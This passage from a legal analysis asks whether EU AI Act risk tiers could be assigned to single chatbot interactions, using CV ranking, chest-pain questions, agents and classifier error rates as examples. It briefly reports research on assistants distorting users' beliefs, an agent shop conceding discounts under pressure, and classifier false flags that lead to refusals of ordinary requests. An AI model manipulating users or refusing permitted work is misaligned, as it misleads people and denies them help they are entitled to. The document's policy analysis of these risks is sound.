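Legislators don't need to know whether the probability of harm is 1% or 9% to set a tier for a type of interaction. Gasiola and colleagues compare several ways of combining probability and severity. The simplest is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results, but a rare catastrophe can then score as low as a common nuisance. They think that under the Act, severity mostly comes first and probability only afterwards. On that approach, asking whether symptoms need urgent care could be a high-risk type of interaction because a wrong answer can kill, even if most people who ask have a strained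 muscle.

Evidence can also correct the risk estimates for types. Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem remains for one person but shrinks when somebody makes many predictions. Two models might give average risks of 9% and 1% for the same 10,000 chest-pain questions. If 850 of those people turn out to be seriously ill, the second model is clearly wrong, and if 500 do, both models are wrong. Whether or not the employee is seriously ill, that one outcome would be compatible with either model.

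This only works if somebody learns the outcomes. Hospitals can follow up their patients, but the provider of a general assistant rarely finds out whether a user was ill, and an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. So for many types of interaction, legislators would have to base the tier mainly on severity and revise it using poor data.

They would also have to choose how broad each type should be. "Questions about health" would put a query about vitamin tablets in the same tier as one about chest pain, while "questions about chest pain from women of 40 who don't smoke" would be too narrow to collect evidence on. No choice of breadth is neutral, so the law would need to list the types, much as Annex III lists uses.

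The probability of harm also depends on which event is assessed. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm from one given interaction is usually low, while the chance that *some* interaction causes harm during the year may be high. If each ranking has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm and customers request 200,000 rankings a year, the chance of at least one such harm is about 86%. Both figures are correct, but a provider arguing for a lower tier would quote the first. A provider that counted only harms it had observed could even report a probability of zero by collecting less data. Interaction-level grading would make it easier to quote the lower figure, because a single interaction would seem the natural event to assess.

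### Single acts that already have grades

The law already grades acts such as card payments and drone flights, and a request to rank five people can be graded in the same indirect way. The grade depends on the act's features, so a bank that grades a 300-euro payment would give the same grade to any other payment with those features.

Telephone triage is a closer comparison, because it starts with a conversation. In the Dutch service that Manten and colleagues studied, an assistant checks that the caller is conscious and breathing, then asks seven set questions about the pain, including how long it has lasted and whether it spreads. Software uses the answers to assign one of five urgency levels, from an immediate ambulance to advice alone. The assistant can change the level after consulting a doctor, and staff reconsidered it for 16.4% of women and 12.9% of men.

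Trained people grade individual chest-pain conversations thousands of times a year, even though nobody knows a caller's true probability of a heart attack. The grades are useful but not very accurate. Of the 46 women who turned out to have acute coronary syndrome, 33 got the highest urgency level. The service asks for the facts it needs and can send a doctor, whereas a general assistant may have only one sentence to judge from.

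Courts also judge single acts, and in far more detail, for example, when they decide whether a doctor was careless with one patient. But they do so after the event, with witnesses and a known result, whereas a tier is useful only if people know it in time to act on it.

One part of the AI Act might seem to require a grade for each person. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that providers of high-risk systems must report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They are concerned that several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the same applicant, so that her rejection depends on which model the provider picked. They suggest that providers train a number of such models, measure how much these disagree about each person, and give deployers that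 information. A recruiter could then look more closely at the cases where the models disagree.

This would be a useful measurement of a single case, but it measures how arbitrary a result is, not how harmful. Ten models trained on the same biased hiring records might all reject the same applicants. The Act also refers to specific persons "or groups of persons", so a provider could probably comply by giving figures only for groups.

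### Where an interaction begins and ends

Even with a good list of types, somebody has to decide which messages to grade together. The HR employee might ask the assistant when each of the five candidates last used payroll software, then ask it to sort the list by most recent use, and finally ask, "So whom should I ring first?" The first request is for facts, the second looks like clerical sorting, and the third asks for a recommendation. If each message is a separate interaction, only the last is clearly high-risk, although the assistant has already put the candidates in order by then. If all three are one interaction, it was high-risk from the start, but nobody could have known that when she typed the first message.

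Grading each message would encourage people to split a task into pieces that each look harmless. Grading the whole session would avoid this, but it would put the translated letter in the same tier as the ranking, which is the problem interaction-level tiers were meant to solve. The task is probably the best unit, even though it has no fixed length and the provider has to infer where it ends.

If tiers attach to tasks, a task's tier would need to carry over to later requests that act on its result. When the employee asks for polite rejection letters to the three candidates at the bottom of the list, the request is ordinary office work in itself, but it puts the ranking into effect. The employer should finish any human review before the letters go out, so the request for letters has to take the ranking's tier. Her chest-pain question doesn't depend on the ranking, so it need not take that tier.

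Memory makes the boundary of an interaction harder to find, because many assistants keep information from earlier sessions. Suppose the employee remarked in March that people who change jobs often are unreliable, and the assistant stored this as a preference. In June she asks for a factual summary of five CVs, and the assistant emphasizes every short job. A colleague without that stored preference could make the same request and get a neutral answer. Someone reading only the June conversation could not tell why the two answers differed.

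Stored information can also move someone from one reference class to another. If the assistant knows from last month that the employee is 62 and has heart disease, her question about chest pain is more serious than the same words from a stranger. A sensible rule would count any stored information the assistant uses as part of the interaction. Nobody could then grade the interaction from the transcript alone, so the provider would have to keep a record of what the assistant retrieved.

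### Which duties fit inside an interaction?

A tier assigned to an interaction has to impose duties on someone. A practical test of a duty is whether it would still help the five candidates if the employer or provider started work on it when the ranking request arrived.

| Duty | Possible once the request has arrived? | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that AI is involved | Yes | A notice and a way to deliver it |
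| Check that the input is relevant | Yes | Instructions on what the system needs |
| Keep a log | Yes | A recording function |
| Have a person review the result | Yes, with some delay | A trained reviewer with authority to change it |
| Refer the user to a doctor or crisis service | Yes | A way to recognise the need |
| Govern the training data | No | The duty itself |
| Test accuracy and robustness | No | The duty itself |
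| Write technical documentation | No | The duty itself |
| Pass a conformity assessment | No | The duty itself |

Referral comes from the laws on companion chatbots, and the rest are among the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The division roughly follows the one between deployers and providers. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that a deployer must use a high-risk system as its provider intended and supply relevant and sufficiently representative input data. The employee could do some of this at her desk, for example by checking that she has uploaded all five CVs in full. Providers must address accuracy while they design the system and declare its accuracy levels in the instructions.

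Human oversight depends on both the single interaction and the system's design. A recruiter can reconsider a ranking the same afternoon only if the provider designed the assistant to show why it ranked one candidate above another. Otherwise she can do little except repeat the work herself or approve the list.

The last four duties could not be met during the interaction, however fast the work was done. Training data shaped the model long before the employee opened it. A provider could in theory hold her request until it had tested the assistant on thousands of CVs, but the vacancy would be filled before she got an answer. Testing the assistant on only her five candidates would show very little, since nobody knows the correct ranking.

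An interaction-level tier could still be used to block a ranking request unless somebody has already tested the assistant for rankings, much as New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses a hiring tool. This is a much smaller change from the present Act than it sounds, because somebody would still have to choose the high-risk tasks and assess the product beforehand.

### Unequal treatment

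Discrimination is sometimes visible in a single exchange, as when a recruiter tells the assistant to exclude applicants over 50. More often it appears only in totals across many exchanges. Suppose an employer uses an assistant to screen 100 men and 100 women, and invites 30 of the men and 20 of the women to interview. Each rejection may have a plausible explanation.

American employment law has a rough test for such totals, the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that is generally evidence of adverse impact. Here the women's rate is 20% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 67%, which is well below 80%. The employer would have had to invite 24 women to meet the threshold.

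Even with 200 applicants, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten if the assistant treated men and women alike. If the selection rates stayed the same but each group had 1,000 applicants, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap. With five candidates the test is useless, because if the employee interviews one person from a group of three men and two women, one sex has a selection rate of zero whoever she picks.

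A provider could check a single request for bias by changing a candidate's name and running it again. This is worth doing, but an assistant's answers can vary between runs, so the provider would have to repeat the comparison many times before it could attribute a difference to the name. It would then be using the request to test the system.

It is also possible that no one holds the totals. A small firm that hires twice a year will never have enough applicants to reveal a pattern. The provider may handle rankings for thousands of such firms, but it usually doesn't know the applicants' sex or ethnic origin, or which applicants the firms invited. Tiers for interactions could require each firm to keep a log, and a regulator could combine the logs. But a finding of unequal treatment would still concern the combined total rather than any interaction in it.

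### Dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot also builds up gradually. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 paper by Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

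The participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 300 each. Voice seemed at first to lead to less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study.

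That last result doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voice and the topics but not the time people spent, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Later trials with about 3,500 people give better evidence of cause. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how relationship-seeking a model was. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more desire for AI companionship in future. A month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

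It would be hard to find the dangerous message among the 300. Talking to a chatbot about a bad day is usually harmless, and grading each exchange by its content would correctly place nearly all of them in a low-risk tier. The three-hour reminders in California and New York are based on duration instead, but they would miss someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes every night for a year. To notice that pattern, a provider would have to track the same person over time, which raises privacy problems.

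### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email and calendars, with little supervision. Suppose the HR employee tells an agent to clear the recruitment inbox and fill Thursday's six interview slots. The agent opens 40 applications, copies each applicant's years of experience into a table and sorts it. It then books the first six people on the list and files the other 34 applications. Each step looks clerical, and the employee never asked for a ranking, but together the steps have selected six applicants and rejected 34.

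Schnurr describes a general form of this case, in which a provider adds planning and tool use to a chat assistant and a company connects it to its internal systems. The agent may then contribute to a high-risk purpose although nobody deployed it for that purpose. He thinks Article 25(1)(c) fits such agents badly, because the rule is written for cases where somebody deliberately changed what the system was for. In the inbox example, a careful manager could at least have foreseen a selection from the employee's instruction. With a broader instruction, such as "keep the department running while I'm away", it would be hard to identify any decision to use AI for hiring.

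Systems that each work properly can also cause harm together. In another of his cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's scores. When the first system's provider improves its scores for elderly patients, the alarms may become less reliable, even though the alarm system has not changed. An inspector who checked either system alone might find nothing wrong.

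Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that the Act wrongly treats AI as a fixed product whose risks a provider can identify before sale. An agent's risks depend on where it operates, which tools it can use and what its users permit it to do. A company can change all of these in an afternoon without changing the model or the system's stated purpose, so the risks can increase without any change in the legal duties.

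Their main example is a small office shop that Anthropic had its Claude model run in 2025. The agent found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss. At the *Wall Street Journal*, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Although giving away the console was plainly a mistake in itself, a single discount is not, and an observer would have had to see the whole month's sales to know that the agent was failing. The models have improved since then, but even a better agent would produce results that an observer could not see in any single step.

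This argument counts against classifying whole products, but it doesn't favour classifying single interactions instead. If an agent's risk depends on its tools and permissions, a regulator learns more from knowing that it can read applications and send invitations than from reading any one of its steps. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to consider the setting in which an agent works and to keep monitoring its behaviour after release. They also mention state laws in California and New York that place duties on large developers rather than on particular systems, though these laws may not cover capable agents from small firms.

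The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for providers of the most capable models to test them with tools and over sequences of actions, as well as on single requests. For the recruitment inbox, the equivalent unit to grade would be the whole run, from the employee's instruction to the last filed application. Her employer knows the agent can access the applications and the interview calendar, so it could assign the run a tier before the run started. It could then withhold permission to send invitations until a person had looked at the 34 applications the agent was about to file.

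## Can the risk of an interaction be recognised while it is happening?

Software can recognise the broad subject of a conversation fairly well while it is happening. It is much worse at recognising the facts that decide a legal tier, such as whether the person pasting in a CV is a recruiter. High-risk requests are also probably rare, so even an accurate classifier could raise mostly false alarms. These would matter little if a flag only triggered a short notice, but a great deal if it made the assistant refuse to answer.

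### How mixed is real use?

Many people use the same assistants for work and private matters. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about 30% of consumer use is for work. The split is more even on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) classed 42% of conversations in February 2026 as personal and 12% as coursework, which leaves about 46% for work.

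*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analyses 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to donate. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations, depending on the country, and work and coursework each made up about a fifth. The donors did paid online piecework and many were students, so a sample of office workers would include a larger share of work conversations.

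According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical, emotional and investment questions.

Health was the largest single topic in the donated data from India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money. Requests for personal guidance on health were therefore about 1.6% of the total. That figure would include questions like "Should I see a doctor about this?" but not general ones like "What causes chest pain?"

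None of these studies measures how often employers use AI to rank job applicants. The recruitment conversations they describe come mostly from job seekers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that drafting CVs, applying for jobs and preparing for interviews were among the most common work tasks, though this partly reflects who took part. A classifier that treated every CV as a sign of hiring would probably flag more job seekers than recruiters.

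The closest thing to a large trial of grading single interactions is an academic study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It used software to grade 249,834 Claude.ai conversations by how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. About 34% contained no task to grade. Of the rest, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes, so high-stakes tasks appeared in about 8% of all conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the study found consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations, but that is true only of conversations with a task. Consequential and high-stakes tasks together appeared in about 37% of all conversations.

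These grades don't correspond to legal tiers. Legal and financial guidance scored highest, with about 24% of its conversations in the top grade. Personal health and lifestyle guidance scored lower on average than software development, presumably because most such questions are about topics such as diet and sleep. That average is a poor guide to a question about chest pain.

### Conversations that change subject

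Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. The example session is therefore uncommon but not very rare.

Most of these studies would handle the HR employee's conversation badly, because they give each conversation one label. Anthropic's study of personal guidance used the most prominent topic, so it could miss a medical question asked alongside three office tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took the topic from the first five exchanges. If the employee asked for two revisions of her letter, her question about chest pain would come in the sixth exchange and could not affect the label.

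OpenAI's researchers classified single messages instead, using up to ten earlier messages as context, because some people use one long conversation for many subjects. Classifying single messages is closer to what an interaction-level tier would need, but it is also harder, since a message like "And which of them is best?" can't be understood without the ones before it.

### How often do the labels match human judgement?

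The answer depends heavily on what the software has to recognise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the software's labels with one author's reading of 194 conversations. The two agreed 88% of the time on whether a conversation was work, coursework or personal. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The main error was labelling personal conversations as work, which happened 15 times. This error matters under the AI Act because someone using an assistant privately has no deployer duties.

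The software did far worse at recognising conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections. It found 78% of them, but only 35% of the conversations it put in this class belonged there. Much of the trouble is that people rarely just express a feeling. One user, for example, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. The employee who mentions her chest pain while clearing her desk also mixes a personal disclosure with other matters.

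People also disagree with one another. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study, reports that human labellers sorting 149 test items by topic reached a kappa of only 0.46. Better software won't fix this, because people don't agree on the correct labels. A law that graded interactions would need much sharper definitions than topic labels such as "practical guidance".

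The evidence behind the grades for stakes is even weaker. Shao and colleagues checked each of their questions on ten public conversations. The software matched the human labels 56% of the time at first, and the team then rewrote its instructions until it matched all ten. That is a sensible way to improve instructions, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the team tested the software on the same conversations they had used to revise its instructions. Even on ten new conversations, software that was wrong a quarter of the time would match all ten labels about once in 18 attempts.

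The wording of the question also affects the results. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask its model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. It may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Allowing the answer "nothing notable" fixes this, and a legal classifier would need that option. Anthropic also found that some questions worked on a public dataset but gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because the public conversations were more casual and creative. A regulator that approved a classifier on a standard test set would therefore have to retest it on conversations from each provider's own users.

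Outsiders can check little of this. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says no independent source corroborates the companies' reports. Conversations donated by users help outsiders check how ChatGPT is used. Shao and colleagues drew their own conclusions, but they worked from totals that Anthropic's system had produced and did not see the conversations.

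### Classification in products people already use

AI companies already classify some conversations as they happen. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model. That month it also announced software that estimates whether a user is under 18, which it began rolling out in January 2026. When the user's age is in doubt, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for minors, and an adult can lift them by proving their age. OpenAI gave no error rate with either announcement.

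OpenAI chose tasks where false positives do little harm. Someone wrongly classed as distressed gets a slower answer, and an adult wrongly classed as a minor can appeal. Still, routing shows that a provider can change how it treats a user mid-conversation. A provider could send a ranking request to a version of the assistant tested for ranking, if it had such a version and recognised the request.

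Anthropic's usage policy deals with high-risk uses by contract instead. For uses such as legal advice, healthcare and hiring, a business customer must have a qualified person review the output and disclose that AI was used. Since September 2025 these conditions have covered only products that serve consumers, so they may not apply to a company's in-house recruiter. The policy relies on the customer, rather than software, to recognise these uses.

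*Safety Nudges* (2026), a paper on warning chatbot users about risks in real time, describes a way to classify conversations in two passes, which saves a lot of computing. A model first sorted each conversation into one of 24 topics, and only conversations in three of those topics went on to a finer check for health, legal, financial or family advice. But the finer check looked for legal advice only among conversations labelled "how-to advice", so it would miss a legal question that the first pass had labelled "specific information".

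The researchers also gave the model only the participants' messages, not the chatbot's replies, which suited their aim of learning what people were looking for. But a legal tier may depend on the reply, as it does with factual and evaluative CV summaries. To tell these apart, the provider would have to classify each reply before showing it, so every user would wait slightly longer.

### Can software or people apply the AI Act's categories?

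*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could sort AI systems into the Act's tiers. A language model wrote 339 short descriptions of systems, each meant to illustrate one tier. A second model then looked up relevant articles of the Act and chose a tier for each description.

Precision is the share of the software's assignments to a tier that were correct, and recall is the share of that tier's cases that it found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

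| Tier | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The results for the top two tiers are respectable for a small model in a simple set-up, and a newer model would probably do better. But the software put 71% of the minimal-risk systems in too strict a tier. A similar bias in a live assistant would mostly affect ordinary office work, such as translating a letter, because those tasks are minimal-risk.

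Some errors may be in the answer key. Davvetas and colleagues based the limited tier on Article 50, which covers transparency, and Article 10, although Article 10 sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also acknowledge that some descriptions are ambiguous. For example, a system that manipulates social media to influence voters could be either high-risk or prohibited.

In any case, risk would be harder to recognise in a live conversation. Every description in the benchmark includes who is responsible for the system, its intended use, its type, its input data and the field it operates in, but the HR employee's request to rank five people includes almost none of this.

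Some people find the categories difficult even with a full description and plenty of time. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) gave 78 employees of one large company an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's rules. The researchers observed 11 employees using it, and the other 67 used it alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question about other EU product laws and outside assessment.

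Schnitzer and colleagues saw several people misclassify their systems but didn't calculate an accuracy rate. Some people wrongly answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system instead of considering its intended use. People whose systems had many functions often struggled to classify them with confidence, which suggests that general assistants would also be hard to classify. These people were employees assessing systems from their own work, whereas a classifier in a chat assistant would have perhaps a second to decide and only the user's account to rely on.

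### A million interactions

Suppose an assistant handles a million interactions, of which 10,000 (1%) are high-risk. Its classifier flags 90% of the high-risk interactions (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not high-risk | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

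Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15%, are right. The share is low because harmless interactions outnumber high-risk ones 99 to 1, not because the classifier is bad. A small error rate among the harmless interactions produces more false flags than there are high-risk interactions.

The same arithmetic makes the AI Act benchmark less reassuring. About a quarter of the benchmark's descriptions were of high-risk systems, and 82% of the software's high-risk answers were right. The published figures imply that the software wrongly called about 6.6% of the other systems high-risk. If it made errors at the same rates on traffic where only 1% of requests were high-risk, about 12% of its high-risk answers would be right.

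The share of flags that are right therefore depends heavily on how the law defines "high-risk". If the definition covered 8% of interactions, roughly the share that Shao and colleagues graded high-stakes, about 61% of the flags in the example would be right. The share would be much lower for rare harms. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. If a harm of this sort occurred in one conversation in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

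A provider could run the flagged interactions through a second classifier. If that classifier were equally accurate and made its errors independently of the first, which is optimistic, it would keep 8,100 of the 9,000 correct flags and only 2,475 of the wrong ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. But missed cases would rise from 1,000 to 1,900. A single classifier with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half its flags to be right.

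People who want to avoid a duty can also disguise what they are doing, so an error rate measured on ordinary users will understate how often risky interactions go undetected.

### Which duties tolerate these errors?

| A flag triggers | Effect of 49,500 wrong flags | Effect of 1,000 misses |
|---|---|---|
| A short notice | People see a sentence they didn't need | Some people get no notice |
| Advice to see a doctor | Some needless worry and appointments | Someone seriously ill may get no warning |
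| Review by a second person | 4,125 wasted hours, at five minutes each | Some results go out unreviewed |
| A refusal | Ordinary requests fail | Excluded uses go ahead |

False alarms and misses both do little harm when the classifier only triggers a notice, and the provider can avoid most misses by showing the notice to everybody. When it triggers advice to see a doctor, a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, so the provider should set the classifier to flag doubtful cases, but not so many that people start ignoring the warnings.

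Human review is practical only if something filters the flags first. An employer might manage the review, since its HR department produces few flags and already has someone who can judge them. The provider of a consumer assistant would have to hire reviewers who would spend most of their time on harmless conversations.

A mistaken refusal does more damage. The 49,500 people would include candidates who wanted help with their own CVs. Some would learn how to get past the classifier by rewording their requests.

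A ban or an applicant's legal rights shouldn't depend on whether a classifier flags the interaction. If each of the 1,000 missed requests ranked five applicants, 5,000 people would lose their protection. The law would have to apply to what happened, whether or not it was flagged, and a provider could use the classifier as one way to comply. A better classifier wouldn't help with duties that have to be complete before the interaction, such as testing.

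### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect reader of the text would sometimes misjudge an interaction's risk, because the text often doesn't show whether the user is a recruiter or a candidate, or how heavily a recruiter will rely on the answer.

Sometimes people supply the missing facts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 of the conversations that their software had labelled as expressive and found that nearly all also contained a request. Users listed symptoms before asking about a new medicine, or explained their money troubles before asking what to do. A classifier can use such details when they appear. They partly help in applying Utah's trigger for high-risk interactions, because it covers the collection of health or financial data. Office requests usually contain much less background, and a recruiter has no reason to mention her job.

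A provider may also know from outside the conversation that a customer bought the assistant for its HR department or connected it to a database of applicants. That is better evidence of a high-risk use than most single messages, and it is available before the first request.

It is harder to find out what happens afterwards. Shao and colleagues found that people used the answer unchanged in only 13% of high-stakes conversations, against 21% of ephemeral ones. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only what happened on the screen. A recruiter who asks for three changes to a ranking may still follow it without opening a CV. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts don't show how people acted on the guidance they received. Some users said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A wrong answer is more dangerous for them, but a user who didn't mention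 being in that position would look the same in a transcript as one who had a doctor to call.

### The privacy cost of looking

To grade every interaction, a provider has to inspect them all, including the 99% that turn out to be harmless. Its model already processes each message to answer it, but using personal data to judge what kind of legal situation a user is in may be a separate purpose under the GDPR. The provider would need a legal basis for that purpose. It must also collect no more data than the purpose requires.

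Health data have stronger protection. Article 9 forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A session that starts with a letter and moves on to chest pain could well produce such a set. The employee's consent wouldn't be enough to lift the ban, because the five CVs contain other people's data and one of them may mention a disability.

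Legislators could provide a legal basis by requiring classification. They would then have to show that inspecting everyone's conversations was necessary and proportionate, which is difficult if 85% of the flags are wrong.

The usage studies avoid much of this problem because they publish only totals. Anthropic's system drops any group with too few users, and staff review the results before researchers receive them. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed. Anthropic assesses such data against three criteria from draft EU guidelines on anonymisation, under which nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about them, or infer something specific about them. A run-time flag has to do roughly what these criteria rule out. A label such as "possible heart problem" on the employee's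 account concerns one known person and is itself health data.

At work, the flag could also disclose private information to the employer. An employer that uses a high-risk system has to keep its logs and has good reason to record the ranking, but it should not learn about the employee's chest pain from the same log. The provider could separate the two only if its classifier had labelled both correctly.

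Deleting each label as soon as it had triggered its notice would be safest for users, but nobody could then check how often the classifier had been wrong. Anthropic already has a similar problem, because errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. For its study of personal guidance, staff checked some labels by hand, using conversations that people had sent in as feedback with permission to review them. A provider could audit a legal classifier in the same way, although people who send feedback may not be typical, and a recruiter who knows she is breaking company policy is unlikely to send any.

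## What gaps remain, and which arrangements would close them?

System-level tiers leave four gaps. Private users have no duties as deployers, most advice to individuals falls outside Annex III, customers can continue uses that a provider has excluded only on paper, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet. At least five responses are possible, but none closes all four gaps. A better response would combine tested products for tasks such as ranking applicants, effective limits on those tasks in other products, and light duties for conversations about health, law and money.

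### Private users

Articles 3(4) and 2(10) of the AI Act make an exception for personal, non-professional use. The exception is sensible, since few people would want an inspector to demand logs from a student who uses an assistant for homework. A private user of a high-risk system still benefits from the provider's duties, such as testing. But if the system is outside the high-risk tier, as Company C's assistant is, nobody has high-risk duties towards the user.

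The exception can also affect people other than the user. Suppose a father asks an assistant to rank four applicants to be his children's nanny. Hiring for one's own household is arguably a personal activity, so he need not tell the applicants about the ranking. An agency that ranked the same four people with a high-risk system would have to tell them. Read literally, the purpose-change rule might also apply to the father, because it covers any "other third party". But legislators almost certainly did not expect him to carry out a conformity assessment.

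### Advice that Annex III leaves out

Annex III mostly covers decisions that institutions make about people, and mostly leaves out advice that people use to make their own decisions.

| Subject | Listed as high-risk | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Judging whether someone is creditworthy | Telling her whether to take the loan |
| Insurance | Assessing her risk and pricing her health insurance | Telling her which policy to buy |
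| Law | Helping a court to interpret facts and law | Telling a tenant whether to break her lease |
| Health | Sorting emergency calls and emergency patients | Telling an office worker whether chest pain needs a doctor |

A tool sold for the last task would be a medical device, and therefore high-risk through Annex I, but the HR employee's general assistant is not.

One reason for the pattern is that a borrower can't opt out of the bank's judgement but can ignore an assistant's advice. That reason is weaker for people who use an assistant because they can't afford a lawyer or reach a doctor.

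The Commission can't easily fill this gap, because Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) regretted this limit in *AI Risk Assessment* while the Act was still a draft, and the final text kept it. Financial advice might fit under "essential private services", but advice to a tenant is not obviously part of the "administration of justice", and health has no area of its own. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a new area.

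### Exclusions that exist only on paper

Under Article 3(12), a use that the provider has properly excluded still counts as misuse, however common it is, and paragraph 12 of the draft classification guidelines doesn't expressly require the provider's limits to work in practice. A provider could carefully exclude recruitment in its terms, learn from its own usage figures that thousands of recruiters use its assistant anyway, and still keep the assistant out of the high-risk tier.

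Legislators anticipated this problem while negotiating the AI Act. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes how the Council's position changed. In November 2021 the Council proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, and so no duties. In May 2022 it proposed several high-risk duties for any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use, unless the provider had explicitly excluded such uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that, under this proposal, providers would simply write the exclusion into their terms.

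The Council's final version, from late 2022, added conditions. A provider had to exclude the uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures against it. The final Act has no such rule for general-purpose systems.

### The wait until December 2027

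The new Article 113 delays the high-risk duties, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 111(2) exempts some existing systems for longer, until their design changes significantly, but providers update chat assistants so often that few should stay exempt for long.

### Compensation after harm

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, covers some of the harm that these gaps allow. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An assistant released earlier stays under the 1985 directive, at least until an update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

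The new directive expressly treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the provider was careless. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. A clause in the terms of service that forbids medical questions would therefore not be enough to protect a provider.

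The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. If an assistant wrongly reassured the HR employee and she had a heart attack, she could claim compensation. But the recitals exclude discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses, so three candidates rejected because of an unfair ranking would need another law, such as national discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

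Even the employee might lose, because the recitals say that information is not a product. In *Krone* (C-65/20), decided in 2021 under the old directive, a reader injured her skin by following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI provider could argue that an answer about chest pain is information too. The better view is probably that software is defective if it gives individual users dangerous answers, but no court seems to have settled the point.

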